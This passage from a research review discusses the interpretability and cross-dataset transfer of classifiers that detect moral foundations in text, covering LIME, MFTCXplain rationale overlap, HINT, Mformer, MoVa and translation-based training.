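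The closer two topics were by Tomea's distances, the better a classifier for one did on the other, with a correlation of −0.79 between distance and macro-F1. The correlation may reflect how much a classifier forgets more than how well it transfers, because Liscio and colleagues trained each classifier on the other six topics before finishing with its own. Each classifier had therefore already learned from the topics that were supposed to be new, which may be why some scores on the Black Lives Matter tweets reached 88 out of 100.

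### The word "unification"

In *Evaluating interpretability of state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*, Constantinescu, Liscio and Murukannaiah compared explanations of three classifiers trained on the same corpus. These were an LSTM, which is a recurrent network like Guarini's but with a better memory; FastText, a much faster classifier that averages the embeddings of a text's words; and BERT. The LSTM had a macro-F1 score of 0.50, FastText 0.57 and BERT 0.67.

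The explanations came from LIME, a tool that repeatedly alters a text, records how the prediction changes, and fits a weighted sum with one weight per word. LIME usually highlighted one word for the LSTM, sometimes highlighted words such as "who" and "the" for FastText, and tended to highlight several relevant words for BERT. Only BERT classified "we stand against all forms of injustice" as fairness; the other two models predicted cheating, apparently because of the word "injustice". The researchers judged BERT the most interpretable.

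One of the paper's examples casts doubt on this. BERT gave a tweet a probability of 0.86 for loyalty, and LIME attributed 0.41 of it to the word "unification". Deleting the word should therefore have left 0.45. Instead, BERT no longer predicted loyalty but care and non-moral. The word "prejudice", which had counted towards loyalty, now counted towards care.

A weighted sum cannot describe this behaviour because it gives each word a fixed effect, whereas in a transformer a word's effect depends on the words around it. This dependence on context lets BERT handle negation, but it also makes BERT's explanations less reliable. The researchers found that word weights nearly always explained the LSTM's surprising predictions, so the LSTM may have had the more faithful explanations even though it is the cruder model. They inspected selected sentences and did not count how often the explanations failed,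 so it is hard to say how general this is.

### Words that people would have marked

*MFTCXplain* provides a human standard for judging such highlights. Its annotators marked the words that justified each moral label in 3,000 tweets. The researchers then asked two language models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of GPT-4o, to label the tweets and quote the words that justified their labels.

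The study measures overlap by dividing the number of words that both selections contain by the number that either contains. If a person marks two words and a model quotes those two plus four more, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators, so only they allow a comparison with human agreement:

| Portuguese tweets | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Between two annotators | 0.55 to 0.63 |
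| Between Llama and annotators | 0.29 to 0.34 |
| Between GPT-4o and annotators | 0.10 to 0.24 |

The gap is real but somewhat exaggerated. Discussing their disagreements had raised the annotators' agreement with each other, and the models agreed less with people partly because they quoted more words than people marked. When the researchers counted only the best-matching human passage for each tweet, Llama's overlap rose as high as 0.57, so it may often have found one of the right passages but quoted unnecessary words around it.

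The models were worse at identifying the moral concern than at detecting hate speech. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 for moral labels and from 0.61 to 0.84 for hate speech, even though a moral prediction counted as correct if it matched any of up to three human labels.

These overlaps measure plausibility. A model can quote "betrayed" even if that word didn't lead it to output "loyalty", and quoted words that seem odd may be the ones that did affect its output. A simple test of faithfulness would be to delete the quoted words and run the model again.

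### Explanations in layers

Yan and colleagues designed a classifier, HINT, that produces its explanation as part of making the prediction. It works in three steps:

1. For each sentence, it computes one representation from words that help to predict the label and another from words that indicate the topic.
2. It links sentences on similar topics and mixes their representations.
3. It combines the sentences into a representation of the document and predicts one label.

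The explanation follows the same steps. For a negative film review, it highlights important words, gives each sentence a topic and a positive or negative verdict, and groups the sentences by topic. A reader can see that the complaints are about the acting and the plot.

HINT did well on both tests of interpretability. When the researchers deleted the 60 words that HINT ranked most important, accuracy on film reviews fell by 4.6 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for the words chosen by VMASK, a classifier that highlights single words. Some of HINT's words, such as "werewolf" and "screenwriter", look irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so they would have counted against HINT in a test of plausibility alone.

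Three computer scientists also rated 100 explanations from 1 to 5. HINT's explanations averaged 4.37 for how well they let the raters guess the label, and VMASK's averaged 4.13. The raters scored faithfulness too, but they couldn't see how the model had reached its prediction, so they could judge only whether an explanation agreed with it. The word-deletion test is better evidence about faithfulness.

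Yan and colleagues tested HINT on film reviews, reviews by medical patients and newspaper articles, but not on moral text. The main studies of moral classification have not used it either. It could suit long accounts of a conflict, where one group of sentences might be about the missing money and another about the friendship. But its layers are only larger and larger pieces of text, and its topics would probably resemble the subjects that Nguyen and colleagues found on Reddit. It would also need changes to give a text more than one moral label.

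### Taking a classifier to new sources

A readable concept is of limited use if the classifier recognises it only in the kind of text it trained on. Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) say in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* that transfer between moral datasets is difficult because the datasets differ in subject, how finely they divide the labels, who labelled them and what instructions the labellers were given.

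Word-count dictionaries show that readability does not ensure good transfer. Anyone can see why a dictionary assigned a label, because it counts words from a list. But one widely used list counts "father" as authority and "mother" as care. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, dictionaries often did little better than chance on new datasets.

The researchers' alternative, Mformer, consists of five transformer classifiers, one per moral foundation, trained on tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. Its scores below are AUCs, for which random guessing gives 0.5.

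| Texts | AUC across the five foundations |
|---|---|
| News, same source as training | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| Online debates, new | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Psychologists' short scenarios, new | 0.75 (loyalty) to 0.95 (authority) |
| Rules from Social Chemistry 101, new | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Rules from the Moral Integrity Corpus, new | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Mformer did better on unfamiliar debates than on the news source it had trained on, probably because the news labels were of lower quality. The news annotators had highlighted passages of whole articles, which the researchers later cut into sentences. A low score on a new dataset can therefore result from poor labels rather than poor transfer.

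In 2025 a language model with a good prompt did better on most of the new datasets. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to judge all five foundations in one request. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, compared with asking about each foundation separately. Asking about one foundation while supplying the answers for the other four helped about as much. The labels for the other foundations seem to help a model classify a text, although here they serve as clues and do not strictly limit which labels it can assign.

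With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini beat Mformer on all five foundations in three of the four new datasets in the table. In the fourth, the debates, Mformer was slightly ahead on loyalty and sanctity. Mformer also remained better on its own three sources. Some of GPT-4o-mini's success may come from having seen the test datasets in training, since they were public. Current models are much stronger, so its scores are not an upper limit for prompted models.

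Chen and colleagues also applied the method to psychological questionnaires. It marked 4 of 30 items in a moral foundations questionnaire as relevant to two foundations. For an item stating that laws should above all ensure fair treatment, the model gave a probability of 1.00 for fairness and 0.99 for authority. The researchers treat this as an ambiguity in the questionnaire, but the model may instead have responded to the word "government" in the item, as one of Yu and colleagues' authority features did. Replacing "government" with "a sports club" would help distinguish the two explanations.

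### Other languages and cultures

For *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 labelled tweets and Reddit comments into Polish, for about $200. Classifiers trained on the Polish versions came within about 0.01 to 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on the English originals. Translation evidently preserves most of the cues a classifier needs.

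This result is useful for languages with no labelled texts, but it does not cover how Poles express moral views. English-speaking users wrote the original tweets, mostly about American events, and the labels came from the original annotators. Poles writing for other Poles might express loyalty or sanctity in ways that do not appear in the translated tweets.

*MFTCXplain* uses tweets written in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. The researchers report that both models did consistently worse in Persian and Portuguese, which they attribute to the scarcity of those languages in training data. Their results for moral labels do not show this gap. With all three kinds of prompt, Llama scored higher in Persian than in English, and GPT-4o scored higher in Portuguese than in English. The only clear pattern is that both models scored highest in Italian in nearly every test.

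Even that difference may not be cultural, because the annotators and topics changed along with the language. Three of the languages had a single annotator each, and nearly all the Portuguese tweets came from the period when a Brazilian justice minister resigned. *MoVa* includes arguments from China, India and Africa, and a prompted model did better on them than a classifier trained on American arguments. But these sets contain only 50 to 100 arguments each, too few to show much about individual values.

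*Less Is Moral* (2026) describes CHARM, a classifier that learns partly from the passages marked in *MFTCXplain*. CHARM's five outside test sets include Brazilian Instagram comments. These comments were originally written in Portuguese, but they don't test transfer to a new language because the training data already contain Portuguese tweets.

### Do the failures fall on broad or specific categories?

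On familiar sources, specific categories usually score lower than broad ones. The Delft BERT model had an F1 of 0.84 for "non-moral" and between 0.50 and 0.76 for the ten virtues and vices. The broad label had an advantage because about half the tweets were non-moral, so giving every tweet that label would score about 0.69. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the broad and specific levels separately so that the easier yes-or-no task cannot hide failures on specific values.

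The Delft models' contradictions, however, were mostly at the broad level of moral versus non-moral. In about 3,500 test tweets, BERT predicted both the virtue and the vice of the same foundation only 26 times, but combined "non-moral" with a moral label 94 times. FastText made the second error 400 times. Changing a word in a tweet also tended to change the prediction to "non-moral" rather than to another moral value.

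The labels for the broad category themselves depend on how annotators' judgements are combined. The Twitter corpus includes 4,873 tweets collected for research on hate speech. According to Skórski's figures, at least one annotator saw authority or subversion in a third of them, or about 1,600. Under the majority vote that Liscio and colleagues used, at most 27 kept either label. A classifier trained on labels from one rule would score very poorly against labels from the other, even if it had learned its training labels well.

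Among the moral foundations, loyalty and sanctity transfer least reliably. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 examples, its performance on new datasets improved for care, fairness and authority but got worse for loyalty and sanctity. With 30,000 examples, it improved for most foundations, so a shortage of examples was probably part of the problem.

None of these studies scores "individualizing" and "binding" as labels on new sources, so transfer at the middle level of the hierarchy remains untested. This level might transfer better than the levels on either side. For example, Mformer confused loyalty with authority in a scenario about a head cheerleader who boos her own school's team, but either label would make it a binding violation.
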